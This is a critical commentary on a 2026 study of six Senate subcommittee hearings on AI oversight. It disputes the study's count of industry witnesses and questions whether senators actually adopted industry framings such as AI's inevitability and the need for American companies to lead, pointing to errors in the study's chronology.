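Congressional hearings leave a public record, with video and transcripts, but the record starts after staff have chosen the witnesses. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Across the six hearings, 21 witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony.

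Leach writes that participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and puts industry's share at "ten of sixteen." Her own appendix lists 21 people and gives a more mixed picture:

| Witnesses | Number |
|---|---|
| Technology company executives | 8 |
| Academics whom Leach also counts as industry | 2 |
| Insiders with past or present industry ties, at the last hearing | 3 |
| Other academics | 4 |
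| Media companies and their trade associations | 3 |
| State government | 1 |

Technology executives were the largest group, at 38%. The industry total reaches 13 only if it includes critics such as Yoshua Bengio, who had signed a letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, and William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who testified at a hearing on insiders' perspectives. Counting them as industry voices obscures the views they came to give. The more striking imbalance is that Leach classifies nobody as a current representative of civil society, although one of the academics also advised a California group that works on technology and democracy.

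Leach grouped the witnesses' and senators' statements by theme and found three recurring ideas: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must lead it. She argues that industry supplied these ideas and that senators adopted them, often without the original caveats. For example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer but couldn't yet. At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses."

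That example fits the argument, but in some of the others the senator spoke before the executives did. Leach pairs a statement by Nvidia's William Dally that the AI genie was out of the bottle with a similar one by Senator Cory Booker, as if Booker were repeating it. Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Senator Chris Coons also raised the rivalry with China at the first hearing, before Dally and another executive gave the testimony that Leach presents as the source of the idea. Senators and companies may have shared these views from the start, or picked them up from the same newspapers.

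Even when a senator echoes a witness, the hearings can't show whether the testimony affected legislation. Blumenthal said at the second hearing that he didn't expect a pause in AI development, and Leach attributes this to the industry's claim that AI is inevitable. But Blumenthal gave a different reason, comparing AI to a gold rush with everyone racing for the gold and few law enforcers around. A senator who sees AI this way could still want strict rules.
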